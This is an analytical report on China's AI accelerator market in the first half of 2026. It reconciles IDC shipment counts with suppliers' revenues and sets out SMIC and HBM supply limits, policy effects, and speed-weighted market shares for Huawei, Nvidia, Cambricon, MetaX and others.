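Hygon is a preferred supplier for cautious customers in telecommunications, finance and government, according to Caixin Global. These organizations have a lot of old software, and an outage can do them more harm than a slow chip. They may also find it easier to buy accelerators from a company that already supplies their processors, though no published figure shows how often Hygon sells the two together.

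This advantage may be shrinking. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, told reporters that new compiler languages are gradually removing the barrier CUDA created. He also said leading AI laboratories care less about CUDA than they did two years ago, 东方财富网 reports. But Huawei has its own software platform, so Liao has a reason to play down compatibility with Nvidia's. Provincial banks, unlike leading laboratories, also often can't afford engineers to rewrite their code.

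### Moore Threads

Moore Threads' founder, Zhang Jianzhong, ran Nvidia's business in Greater China until 2020. The company's GPUs handle graphics and physical simulation as well as AI. Its flagship data center GPU is the MTT S5000, which it sells on its own and in complete systems called Kuae clusters. Global Times lists installations in Beijing, Wuxi and Hangzhou.

Moore Threads' net loss fell to 11.6 million yuan in the first half of 2026, from 270.9 million a year earlier. The company made a net profit of 29 million yuan in the first quarter, according to 环球网's *摩尔线程一季报* (2026), so it must have lost about 41 million in the second. Without one-off items, it would have lost 54 million yuan in the first quarter as well.

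Moore Threads' gross margin fell from about 69% in the first half of 2025 to 57% a year later. A shift toward selling complete clusters could explain the drop, because clusters contain equipment that the company buys from others and probably resells at a lower margin. Higher component prices could have had the same effect.

The best evidence for the importance of data centers is in Moore Threads' annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), where the "cloud" product line accounts for 83.67% of costs. Its share of revenue also depends on each product line's margin. That share would be 84% if every line had the same margin, and 94% if the company sold everything else at cost. Desktop graphics cards usually have thinner margins than data-center products, so the figure for 2025 is probably between the two. The share may have been higher in the first half of 2026, when clusters drove growth.

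Moore Threads depends on a few buyers about as much as Cambricon does. Five customers provided 91.36% of its revenue in 2025, and three of them were new to the top five. The largest spent between 397 million and 463 million yuan, up to 31% of that revenue. The company made 27% of its sales through distributors. If IDC counts cards when they ship to distributors, its data may include some that did not yet have a final buyer.

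A single order can make a big difference to a company of this size. In the first quarter of 2026, Moore Threads won a 660 million yuan order for a Kuae cluster. If it delivered the whole cluster by June, that order accounted for 38% of its revenue for the half-year.

IDC's count of Moore Threads' cards is hard to reconcile with these accounts. If the company shipped 50,000 to 70,000 accelerators, it earned at most 25,000 to 35,000 yuan for each, even if all its revenue came from data centers. Its direct costs were about 747 million yuan, or 11,000 to 15,000 yuan per accelerator, compared with about 25,000 yuan for Cambricon in 2025.

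Those averages are low for a company whose growth came from its flagship card and complete clusters. IDC may be counting many older or smaller cards, which would lower the average. Or the actual number may be below 50,000, and the newspaper that saw IDC's data gave too high a range. The company's revenue alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### MetaX

MetaX sells GPUs for training and inference, mainly its C series, to public computing centers, telecom companies and commercial data centers. It is also trying to win customers in finance, health care, energy, education and research, transport, and entertainment. Its software, like Hygon's, is designed to work with programs written for CUDA.

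Its revenue rose 44.67% to 1.324 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, the slowest growth of any company in the table. Global Times reported first-quarter revenue of 562 million yuan, up 75%. That leaves about 762 million for the second quarter, about 28% more than a year earlier.

Most of MetaX's first-half shipments were probably the older C500, because its new C600 went into mass production only in May. According to MetaX's *2026年半年度报告* (2026), the C600 is its first chip to use an entirely Chinese manufacturing process, which should make its supply less vulnerable to US export controls.

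The company reported a net profit of 612 million yuan, mostly because its financial investments gained value. Excluding these gains and other one-off items, it lost 49 million yuan, down from 202 million a year earlier.

MetaX attributes its revenue growth mainly to a significant increase in GPU shipments. If IDC's data also show an increase, MetaX was not one of the two Chinese suppliers that did not grow.

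MetaX's earlier sales give a rough price per chip. It had sold more than 25,000 GPUs in total by the end of March 2025, and almost all of its revenue up to then came from 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Caixin's *Chinese GPU Maker MetaX Doubles Revenue Amid Push for Domestic Chips* (2026) reports revenue of 1.6 billion yuan for 2025, up 121.3%, which implies about 720 million for 2024. Adding about 320 million for the first quarter of 2025 makes 1.04 billion yuan, or about 42,000 yuan per GPU.

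IDC's count of about 66,000 MetaX cards shipped in 2025 implies an average price of only 24,000 yuan. At 42,000 yuan per card, MetaX's 2025 revenue would correspond to about 38,000 cards.

Rounding can't explain the gap, because a share that rounds to 4% of Chinese suppliers' shipments means at least 58,000 cards. MetaX may have sold more of its N series, which probably costs less than the C series and includes inference cards for video processing and small office systems. It may also have cut prices. Otherwise, IDC's estimate for 2025 is too high.

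At these two prices, MetaX would have shipped 32,000 to 55,000 units in the first half of 2026. The top of this range assumes that IDC's figure for 2025 is right and that the average price has not changed since.

### Iluvatar CoreX

Iluvatar CoreX's revenue nearly tripled to 945.7 million yuan in the first half of 2026, mostly because of inference cards. Revenue from the ZK series, for inference, rose from 87 million to 654 million yuan, while revenue from the TG series, for training, rose 38% to 262 million. Iluvatar CoreX's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) attributes the inference growth to higher sales volume and higher prices, so unit sales grew less than revenue.

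By the end of June the company had served more than 380 customers, including internet companies, AI developers, banks and hospitals. Reuters reported that it was negotiating to sell 50,000 chips to ByteDance. If the sale is completed, ByteDance could matter more to the company than most of these customers combined.

The accounts also show that Iluvatar sold server components for 14.8 million yuan, though they had cost it about 186 million. It accepted the loss of 171 million yuan to support long-term customers.

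If those customers also bought accelerators, the cheap components were in effect a discount on the accelerators. Subtracting the loss from accelerator revenue would reduce that revenue by 19%, from 916 million yuan to 745 million. The company doesn't name the customers, so it is unclear how closely the two kinds of sale were connected.

Like MetaX, Iluvatar owed its profit to investments. It reported net profit of 106 million yuan after a gain of 760 million, mainly on shares in a company listed in Shanghai. Without that gain it would have lost about 654 million yuan, more than it lost a year earlier.

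At the two prices estimated for MetaX, Iluvatar's accelerator revenue would correspond to about 22,000 to 38,000 units. This estimate is less certain than the one for MetaX because it uses another company's prices. Most of Iluvatar's revenue comes from inference cards, which usually cost less than training cards, so the upper half of the range is more likely. But the ZK series also includes products for use outside data centers, which IDC's count should leave out.

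### Enflame and its dependence on Tencent

Enflame sells most of its accelerators to Tencent, its largest shareholder. Tencent provided 83.79% of Enflame's revenue in 2025, according to Enflame's listing prospectus. 虎嗅网 reports that Tencent has invested in 11 of Enflame's funding rounds and owns 20.26% of the company.

Enflame gets large orders from Tencent and can test its chips on real work, as Kunlunxin does with Baidu. Tencent gets another source of accelerators and some influence over their design.

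Enflame depends heavily on Tencent, which accounted for about 84% of its revenue in 2025. If Tencent bought a quarter less, Enflame would lose about 21% of its revenue, and its other customers would have to more than double their purchases to make up for it.

Tencent's stake in Enflame gives it only a weak financial reason to prevent this. If Enflame loses 100 yuan of profit, Tencent's share of the loss is about 20 yuan, but Tencent keeps all the savings if it finds a cheaper chip elsewhere.

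Tencent already has alternatives to Enflame. It has reserved Huawei's Ascend chips and is reportedly a customer of Kunlunxin. It also designs its own chip, Zixiao, mainly for its own services, and plans to deploy 100,000 cards of the second version around the end of 2026. That is more than Enflame ships in a year if, as the newspaper account of IDC's data seems to imply, Enflame ships fewer than 50,000 accelerators per half-year.

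While chips are scarce, Tencent can use everything that Enflame and its own designers can deliver, so Zixiao doesn't have to replace Enflame's chips. Tencent's executives told reporters in June that the company would bring in more Chinese chips in the second half of the year, for its own needs and for cloud customers. Enflame faces more risk once supply improves, because Tencent will then be able to choose among suppliers.

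Enflame's revenue has grown very quickly but unevenly. Global Times reports that it rose 1,475% in the first quarter of 2026 and that the company expected an increase of 259% to 289% for the first half. The first-quarter figure mostly reflects a very small base. Because Enflame has one dominant customer, moving a delivery from March to April can also greatly change its quarterly results.

### Biren

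Biren sells GPUs for data centers and is listed in Hong Kong. Its revenue grew 207.2% in 2025 and its gross profit 210.8%, so its gross margin hardly changed. Chinese cloud companies are interested in testing new chips, which could help Biren grow further, but a test may involve only a few dozen cards.

Enflame and Biren had combined revenue of about 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. At 24,000 to 42,000 yuan per accelerator, they would have shipped 57,000 to 100,000 units. If their cards cost as much as Cambricon's, the total could be as low as 36,000. The split between the two companies is unclear.

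### AMD in China

AMD faces the same US export controls and Chinese preference for local suppliers as Nvidia. Reuters reports that many of the computing centers that Chinese local governments built in 2025 came with implicit instructions to "buy Chinese". There is no published figure for AMD's card shipments in the first half of 2026.

Analysts expect Chinese companies, above all Huawei and Cambricon, to take business from both AMD and Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. If Chinese suppliers reached 90%, the two American companies would have at most 10% between them. Nvidia alone still had 34% in the first half of 2026, so the market is far from matching the forecast.

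IDC's GPU figures allow a rough estimate of AMD's shipments. Companies other than Nvidia, Hygon and Moore Threads shipped 173,000 to 213,000 GPUs. Subtracting the estimates for MetaX and Iluvatar leaves 80,000 to 159,000 for AMD and Biren combined. If Biren shipped no more than 50,000, AMD shipped at least 30,000 and fewer than 159,000.

AMD shipped an average of about 80,000 units per half-year in 2025, which is well within this range. So IDC's data doesn't imply that AMD's shipments collapsed along with Nvidia's, or that they grew. The estimate for AMD would be lower if IDC classed Enflame's chips as GPUs, since some of the units assigned here to AMD would then be Enflame's.

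### Chips designed by Tencent and ByteDance

Large internet companies other than Alibaba and Baidu are also designing accelerators. Tencent is the furthest along, with its Zixiao chip. ByteDance reportedly has more than 1,000 people working on chips, but that doesn't show whether any of the chips are in service. DeepSeek is also reportedly developing an inference chip.

It is unclear whether IDC tracks any of them. IDC's list of Chinese suppliers includes five that it doesn't name. If four of those are MetaX, Iluvatar, Biren and Enflame, there is room for only one other company.

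Tencent is a reasonable guess. IDC almost certainly counts the chips that Alibaba and Baidu keep for their own use, so it wouldn't exclude Tencent's Zixiao chip for being used mainly in Tencent's own services. However, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin also have outside customers and publish some information about their sales, which makes their chips easier to count than ones that never leave their designer's data centers.

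IDC's figure for the first half can include only the first version of Tencent's Zixiao chip, if IDC tracks Tencent at all. ByteDance and DeepSeek probably contributed little or nothing to that figure.

### How many units remain unexplained?

Moore Threads' 50,000 to 70,000 units are less than a fifth of the unnamed remainder, and no other published figure covers any of it. The estimates from revenue bring the total closer:

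| Supplier | Units, January to June 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | 50,000 to 70,000 | IDC's data, as reported in the press |
| MetaX | 32,000 to 55,000 | revenue and estimated price |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 22,000 to 38,000 | revenue and MetaX's estimated price |
| Enflame and Biren | 57,000 to 100,000 | combined revenue and MetaX's estimated price |
| AMD and all others | 102,000 to 254,000 | what is left |
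| Unnamed remainder | 365,000 to 415,000 | IDC's total minus the named suppliers |

If every estimate is in the middle of its range, AMD and the remaining suppliers shipped about 180,000 units. If AMD kept to its average 2025 pace, it shipped about 80,000 of them. That leaves 100,000 accelerators, or 5% of the Chinese market, without an obvious supplier.

Most of the remaining chips are probably not GPUs. AMD and Biren could plausibly have shipped all the GPUs that did not come from MetaX, Iluvatar, Hygon or Moore Threads. The non-GPU accelerators are harder to attribute. Companies other than Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon and Kunlunxin shipped 121,000 to 151,000 of them, and Enflame is the only established supplier in that group whose revenue is even roughly known.

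Enflame can't have shipped that many at the prices assumed here. Even if all of the 2.4 billion yuan it shared with Biren were Enflame's, and each card brought in just 24,000 yuan, it would have shipped only 100,000. If it shipped fewer than 50,000, at least 71,000 non-GPU accelerators came from other companies.

Tencent's first Zixiao chips could make up some of the rest. So could FPGAs, if IDC counts them as non-GPU chips here, as it does in its server data. AMD is a major maker of FPGAs, so some of its units may be in that category rather than among the GPUs. Cheap inference cards from smaller Chinese companies are another possibility, since a company can ship tens of thousands of them without earning enough to attract attention.

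The gap may also come from IDC's figures for the larger suppliers. If the disputed 95% share for the four largest non-GPU suppliers is a share of units, Enflame could have supplied nearly all of the remaining 50,000 or so non-GPU units. The 70,000 to 100,000 units that seem to have no supplier would then belong to those four suppliers, and at least one of their published figures would be too low.

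## What drives demand for these chips, and what limits supply?

Chinese chipmakers can sell almost every accelerator they produce. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, has said that his company sells as many chips as it can make, according to 虎嗅网. Restrictions on Nvidia have shifted orders from it to Chinese chipmakers, and businesses need more and more computing power to run AI models. Supply depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading foundry, and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies an accelerator with data.

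### How limits on Nvidia became orders for Chinese chips

According to ABC News, the US cut Huawei off from some of the most powerful chips and chipmaking machines in 2019 and later extended the restrictions to all of China. In October 2022, the US banned exports of the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chips. It also banned the H20 in April 2025 but lifted that ban in July.

China then added its own obstacles. In July 2025, Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia over alleged vulnerabilities and back doors in the H20, according to a broker's report on 东方财富网. By the time President Trump agreed to H200 sales, Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips.

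A Chinese company that wants to buy Nvidia's H200 now needs approval from both the US and Chinese governments. A company planning a data center for next year can't be sure of getting either approval in time, so it has a reason to order Chinese chips even if it would prefer Nvidia's. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has complained that US policy gives Huawei a Chinese market worth $50 billion.

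In May 2026 Huang put Nvidia's share of that market at zero. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of the year. IDC counted 678,000. Both can be right only if IDC's figure consists of cards that reached China unofficially or that distributors and server makers already had in stock. The investment bank Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall to 8% in 2026, far below IDC's 34%.

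If much of Nvidia's remaining volume is smuggled or old stock, it could shrink quickly. A tenth of that volume is 68,000 cards, and Hygon shipped at most about that many in the half-year. The US plans to control the use of computing power as well as physical chips, according to 虎嗅网. That could stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad and lead more of those companies to use domestic suppliers.

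Some orders reach the smaller suppliers only because the larger ones can't deliver. An industry insider quoted in *华为43%，寒武11%*, a July 2026 article from 钛媒体 (TMTPost), said ByteDance turned to Iluvatar CoreX because Huawei couldn't deliver, Cambricon had only just resumed supply, and Iluvatar had chips available. ByteDance may go back to the larger suppliers once they have enough chips.

### Chinese purchasing policy

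China's published policies favor domestic chips but are milder than the reported practice of telling local governments to "buy Chinese". The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued the most recent, a five-year plan for the information and communications industry, in September 2026. One of its aims is a "secure and controllable" industry, as translated in Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026).

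The passage on computing calls for the orderly deployment of clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more accelerators, and for inference facilities where applications need them. It also calls for greater efforts to adapt (适配, to make things work together) to domestic chips, according to extracts in CCTV News's *十万卡集群将越来越多* (2026). It sets no quota for Chinese chips and does not ban foreign ones.

The plan sets a 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity, where one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. MIIT put capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS in mid-2026, up 177% in a year. If both figures use the same measure, China's capacity needs to grow only about 40% a year to reach the target, much more slowly than it grew in the past year.

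Private spending probably drives demand more than the plan does. The plan's table of indicators lists 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure for 2026 to 2030, barely above the 3.7 trillion of the previous five years. That averages 190 billion yuan a quarter for the whole sector. Alibaba and Tencent alone spent more than 120 billion yuan in their latest quarter as they tried to secure computing power.

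The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry* (2025) calls for a more vigorous effort to replace imported semiconductors with domestic ones, according to the summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the plan. Tom's Hardware has also reported on a draft plan for a $295 billion national network of AI data centers, in which 80% of the chips would be Chinese.

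An official evaluation that certifies products as "secure and reliable" may affect sales more directly than any other policy. In 2026 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center added a category for AI training and inference chips, according to ITBear's *浪潮计算机携手芯片伙伴通过安全可靠测评认证* (2026). Certificates range from level I to level III and last three years. For level III, evaluators check, among other things, whether key design and production steps take place in China.

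According to IT168's *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* (2026), buyers in China's program to replace foreign technology used to check whether a product was on the security and reliability assessment list, but now they increasingly compare products' levels. Huawei's Ascend 950 has level II and Kunlunxin's M100 has level I.

According to a broker's note on 东方财富网, chips from eight companies had passed certification by September: Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba, Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. Cambricon is not among them, yet it gained share in the first half of 2026. The internet companies that buy most of its chips evidently don't require the certificate, though it may be essential for sales to government offices.

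### Why growth in inference suits these suppliers

Inference is an easier way into the market than training. A large training run links thousands of chips that must stay in sync, so one faulty card or slow connection can hold up the rest. An inference request usually needs only a few chips. A customer can therefore move one service to a Chinese accelerator and compare the cost per answer while still training on Nvidia chips. Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

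Specialized chips can also reduce the cost of inference. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate that custom chips are 1.5 to 3 times as energy-efficient as general-purpose GPUs on suitable inference tasks, and cut the cost of computing by at least 35%. It doesn't name the institution behind the estimate, and "suitable" could cover many tasks or only a few. But even a much smaller saving would add up for a customer that runs the same model all day. Baidu gives the example of the insurer Taikang, whose 3,500 AI agents process 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day.

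Software has become less of an obstacle too. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, most Chinese chipmakers took more than ten days to get it running, according to 金证研. By September 2025, some could support a new DeepSeek model the day it came out, and in October 2026 several did the same for Step 5 Preview, another developer's model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thinks AI coding tools can make up for the lack of Nvidia's software, and that manufacturing capacity will be the main bottleneck for the next two years.

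### From wafer to finished accelerator

Making an accelerator takes at least three kinds of company. A foundry prints many copies of the processor on a silicon wafer. A memory maker stacks memory chips to produce HBM. A packaging company then cuts up the wafer and mounts each working processor next to its HBM on a base with very fine wiring, which lets data move between them quickly. A shortage at any one of these stages holds up the others.

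SMIC makes most advanced Chinese AI chips on a process called N+2, roughly equivalent to what other foundries call 7 nanometers. SMIC doesn't have the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC uses for its most advanced chips, so it exposes the same layer several times with older equipment. According to 钛媒体, each wafer takes two to three times as long to produce as at TSMC and costs 40% to 50% more.

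SMIC also has to throw away many of the chips it makes. Its yield, the share of chips that work, only passed 50% in 2025, according to the same article. Raising the yield from 50% to 60% would produce a fifth more working chips from the same number of wafers.

Packaging is another way to get more out of SMIC's equipment. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) discusses a strategy in which SMIC doubles its wafer capacity and Huawei combines smaller pieces of silicon in one package. Smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect, so more of each wafer is usable. However, 金证研 reports that several listed computing-chip makers and advanced-packaging providers have orders that run into 2027.

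### Where the suppliers have their chips made

Chinese chip designers rarely name their foundries, partly because publicity could attract US sanctions. Most of the following comes from 钛媒体, which cites a source only for Kunlunxin.

| Supplier | Where its accelerators are made, as far as known |
|---|---|
| T-Head | TSMC in the past, now moving to SMIC |
| Cambricon | SMIC, at a plant in Beijing |
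| Kunlunxin | mainly Samsung in the past, now moving to SMIC |
| Hygon | reportedly SMIC |
| Moore Threads and Biren | reportedly SMIC, with low priority |
| MetaX | in China for the C600, foundry not named |
| Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame | not known |

Kunlunxin's dependence on Samsung kept it off the first official list of secure AI chips in May, according to The Information, cited by 钛媒体. Its M100 has since passed the evaluation, which suggests that Kunlunxin is making progress in moving away from Samsung. But changing foundries takes time, because engineers have to adapt a design to the new factory's process and retest it.

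These moves also increase competition for SMIC's manufacturing capacity. T-Head and Kunlunxin used to add to China's supply by having chips made abroad, but now they need some of the same capacity as other Chinese chipmakers. AMD doesn't compete for that capacity because TSMC makes its accelerators.

### The estimate of 4.2 million against 2.6 million

The most widely repeated estimate of the shortage puts demand for Chinese AI chips at 4.2 million in 2026 and SMIC's N+2 output at 2.6 million. Huawei has 43% of the capacity under a five-year contract, and Cambricon has 9% to 11%. In October, 虎嗅网 attributed these numbers only to unnamed "institutions".

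The totals seem to go back at least to the 钛媒体 article, published on July 5 under the pen name 半呆君. The writer claims to have gone through the data for 2026 but names no source for them. Both articles may draw on an analyst's report, but neither identifies one.

The percentages can still be compared with IDC's count for the first half:

| Supplier | Share of N+2 capacity | Units in an average half-year | Units shipped, January to June 2026 |
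|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 43% | 559,000 | 572,000 |
| Cambricon | 9% to 11% | 117,000 to 143,000 | 90,000 to 100,000 |
| T-Head | 5% to 8% | 65,000 to 104,000 | 133,000 |
| Other Chinese suppliers | 38% to 43% | 494,000 to 559,000 | 365,000 to 535,000 |
| All Chinese suppliers | 100% | 1.3 million | 1.17 million to 1.33 million |

The article matches IDC's figures surprisingly well, especially since it appeared three months before them. T-Head shipped more than its allocation, perhaps because some of its chips still came from TSMC. Cambricon shipped less, which fits its large stock of unfinished products.

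But the estimate doesn't match the article's other numbers. The article puts N+2 capacity at 70,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with 15,000 going to Huawei and 3,000 to 4,000 to Cambricon. Those are 21% and about 5% of the total, half of the stated shares. The stated shares are correct only if the total is about 35,000 wafers a month, which could be SMIC's average for the year or an earlier figure.

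The conversion from wafers to chips is even harder to follow. A standard wafer has room for about 65 very large processors of 800 square millimeters, of which about 32 would work at a 50% yield. But making 2.6 million AI chips a year from 35,000 wafers a month would mean only about six chips per wafer. Either many of the wafers go to other products, such as Huawei's phone processors, or the total is wrong. If Huawei's 43% includes wafers for phones, its close match with IDC's count is a coincidence.

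The article also gives 500,000 chips a year as Cambricon's maximum output, although 11% of 2.6 million is only 286,000. It puts ByteDance's 2026 budget for Cambricon chips at 25 billion yuan, the same as in 2025, when Cambricon's entire revenue was 6.5 billion yuan.

The demand figure is also hard to check. IDC's forecast implies a market of almost 4.8 million accelerators in 2026, including Nvidia's, so 4.2 million would be 88% of all those sold. State television has put demand for computing power at more than ten times supply. Neither source explains what it counts as demand, and customers may want far more chips than they could pay for or install.

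There is better evidence that SMIC's capacity limits individual companies. In December 2025, Cambricon was reportedly planning to more than triple its output, and TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for SMIC's N+2 capacity could prevent this. Tripling the 116,000 units that IDC counted for Cambricon in 2025 would mean about 350,000 in 2026. Cambricon shipped at most 100,000 in the first half.

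### The memory shortage

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be a tighter limit than chip production at SMIC. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) called HBM the bottleneck for Huawei. Epoch AI, a research group, reached the same conclusion and does not expect growth in Chinese HBM production to let Huawei catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Both analyses concern Huawei, but the smaller suppliers need the same kind of memory and have less money to secure it.

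The memory shortage is worldwide. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, according to a May 2026 article on 虎嗅网. Memory makers also cut investment in 2023 and 2024, before demand took off. SK Hynix, a leading HBM maker, thinks the shortage could last until 2030.

Growth in inference adds to the problem. To produce each new token, a chip has to read much of the model from memory, so its speed often depends more on memory than on calculation. Designers respond by adding more memory to each accelerator. The memory in 100,000 of T-Head's Zhenwu 810E cards would be enough for only about 44,000 of its planned V900s.

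### Forecasts for late 2026 and 2027

IDC forecasts that total shipments will rise 19% in 2026 while GPU shipments fall 9%. That implies shipments of about 2.75 million units in the second half, including 1.34 million to 1.47 million GPUs and 1.28 million to 1.41 million non-GPU accelerators. Non-GPU shipments would be 26% to 39% higher than in the first half.

That is hard to reconcile with the estimate of SMIC's output. If Chinese suppliers can make 2.6 million accelerators in 2026, they have 1.27 million to 1.43 million left for the second half. Non-GPU accelerators alone would account for almost all of these, leaving very few for Chinese GPU makers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. Nvidia and AMD would then have to supply nearly all the GPUs, about twice what Nvidia shipped in the first half.

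So IDC must expect a recovery at Nvidia, much higher output from Chinese factories, or a large supply of Chinese chips from stock or foreign foundries. Press accounts don't give IDC's reasoning. The 9% fall is a forecast for the whole year, but *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), by the investment group AdValorem, attributes it to the absence of Nvidia's B200 and B300 from the first-half data. 凤凰网 reports that IDC didn't specify whether it counted those chips.

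Other forecasts for 2026 vary widely. Goldman Sachs expected Chinese chips to pass 50% of shipments, according to DIGITIMES's *中國AI晶片加速自主化 2026年本土方案比重望突破50%* (2026). They already had at least 58% in the first half, by IDC's count. TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to capture 90% of the market, which would leave little room for unofficial imports.

Morgan Stanley forecast in October that China's self-sufficiency rate would rise from 45% in 2026 to 68% in 2027, 77% in 2028 and 95% in 2030, according to 东方财富网. This rate is probably not a share of units. The bank expects Chinese suppliers to ship 4.8 million accelerators in 2027.

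The jump in 2027 depends on the assumption that China's capacity for advanced chips and Chinese companies' HBM production will both grow. They would have to grow fast. If Chinese suppliers keep their first-half share of the market IDC forecasts for 2026, they will ship 2.8 million to 3.1 million units this year. Reaching 4.8 million in 2027 would require shipping 53% to 74% more. If each accelerator also had 50% more memory, as T-Head's M890 has over the 810E, they would need 2.3 to 2.6 times as much HBM.

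### Why supply could stay short

According to 虎嗅网, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects the shortage to last until at least 2030. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, finds that demand for AI computing is growing more than three times as fast as supply. Alibaba sells both chips and computing power, so it would benefit from a long shortage, but Wu's view is supported by how long factories take to build.

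SMIC plans to add capacity for about 40,000 wafers a month in 2026 and spend $8.1 billion, according to 钛媒体. A comparable new production line takes three to five years, from ordering equipment to reaching a good yield. Lines that SMIC has already started could increase supply in 2027, but deciding to build another now would add little before 2030.

Scarce capacity also favors companies with cash, because chip designers have to pay in advance to reserve capacity, while their customers often pay late. In the first half of 2026, MetaX's operations used about 1.3 billion yuan in cash, almost as much as its revenue, and Moore Threads' used about 2.1 billion, more than its revenue. Alibaba and Baidu can cover such shortfalls at their chip units, but independent companies have to keep raising money.

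The shortage could end sooner than Wu expects. Customers who fear long delays may order from several suppliers and cancel what they don't need, so order books can exaggerate demand. Beijing could also approve more imports of the H200, which would add supply without any new Chinese factory. That would hurt suppliers like Iluvatar most, since some of their customers came to them only because nobody else could deliver.

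## What does a count of units leave out?

A count of units leaves out how fast the accelerators are, what they cost and what customers use them for. Speed makes the biggest difference. Weighting each accelerator by its peak speed shrinks the 38% share held by suppliers other than Nvidia and Huawei to between 8% and 36%. The range is wide because IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted, and Nvidia's B200 is about 17 times as fast as the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China.

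### How fast the chips are

Peak speed is the number of calculations a chip can do per second when every part of it is busy. The table gives it for calculations on 16-bit numbers. The last column converts each supplier's first-half shipments into the number of Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, that would have the same total peak speed.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion calculations per second) | Memory | Shipments in H100s |
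|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head Zhenwu 810E | about 200 | 96 GB | 27,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 256 to 345 | 80 GB | 23,000 to 35,000 |
| Kunlunxin P800 | 345 | not known | 24,000 to 31,000 |
| Hygon K100 | 192 | 96 GB | 10,000 to 13,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 100,000 if all Nvidia units were H20s |
| Nvidia H200 | about 1,000 | 141 GB | 678,000 if all were H200s |

The P800's speed comes from TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026). T-Head says its newer M890 runs at 600 trillion calculations per second and has three times the 810E's performance, which puts the 810E at about 200 trillion. This is consistent with Caixin Global's *Alibaba’s New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026), which places the 810E between the H20 and the A800, an older Nvidia chip for China with a peak of about 312 trillion.

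The M890's speed is less certain. In *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA’s Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip*, Mujtaba calls it three times as fast as the H20 and comparable to Nvidia's A100, but 600 trillion operations per second is four times the H20's speed and about twice the A100's.

Epoch AI collected three conflicting figures for the Siyuan 590. A slide attributed to Cambricon's co-founder gives 345 trillion, a Bernstein report implies 281 trillion, and a published 8-bit speed implies 256 trillion. The Bernstein report also gives the H20's speed.

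The Hygon figures are the least reliable because they come from EvoKernel's *海光 DCU K100*, an entry in an unofficial hardware database. The memory figure is especially doubtful. For the H200, the table uses the H100's speed because the two chips differ mainly in memory. Nvidia lists 2,000 trillion for the H100, but that figure assumes a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Without the shortcut, the speed is half that.

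By this measure, T-Head has no clear lead. It shipped at least 33,000 more accelerators than Cambricon, but Cambricon's and Kunlunxin's chips are faster, so any of the three could be first. T-Head's total also depends on how many M890s it shipped before July. If they made up a tenth of its units, the total would be equivalent to about 32,000 H100s instead of 27,000.

### How the market shares change

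Shares of the whole market also depend on unnamed suppliers whose products are unknown. If their accelerators were as fast on average as those from T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon, all suppliers other than Nvidia and Huawei together shipped the equivalent of about 190,000 H100s.

The total computing power of Huawei's shipments depends on the mix of chips. Huawei says a server with eight Ascend 950DT chips reaches 3.4 petaflops, or 425 trillion calculations per second per chip. The 950DT is not due until the fourth quarter, but Epoch AI notes that the 950PR uses the same compute die. The older 910C reaches up to 800 trillion. At the midpoint between 425 and 800 trillion, Huawei's shipments would equal about 350,000 H100s in computing power.

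| Assumption about Nvidia's 678,000 units | Nvidia | Huawei | All other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not weighted by speed | 34% | 28% | 38% |
| All H20s | 16% | 55% | 30% |
| Mostly H20s, some smuggled faster chips | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| All H200s | 56% | 29% | 16% |
| All B200s | 76% | 16% | 9% |

The mixed case uses the estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) that about 280,000 Nvidia chips, with the combined computing power of 480,000 H100s, were smuggled into China in 2025. It assumes that half as many arrived in the first half of 2026 and that Nvidia's other units were as slow as H20s.

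If Huawei's mix also varies, the other suppliers' share has a full range of 8% (if Huawei shipped only 910Cs and Nvidia only B200s) to 36% (if Huawei shipped only 950s and Nvidia only H20s).

China's official figures make the B200 case very unlikely. In that case, the accelerators shipped in six months would add about 2,240 EFLOPS, more than the 2,185 EFLOPS that the industry ministry counted in the whole country in mid-2026. The ministry's total grew by about 1,400 EFLOPS in a year, or an average of about 700 per half-year. That is closest to the H20 case, at about 640 EFLOPS, and the mixed case, at about 860.

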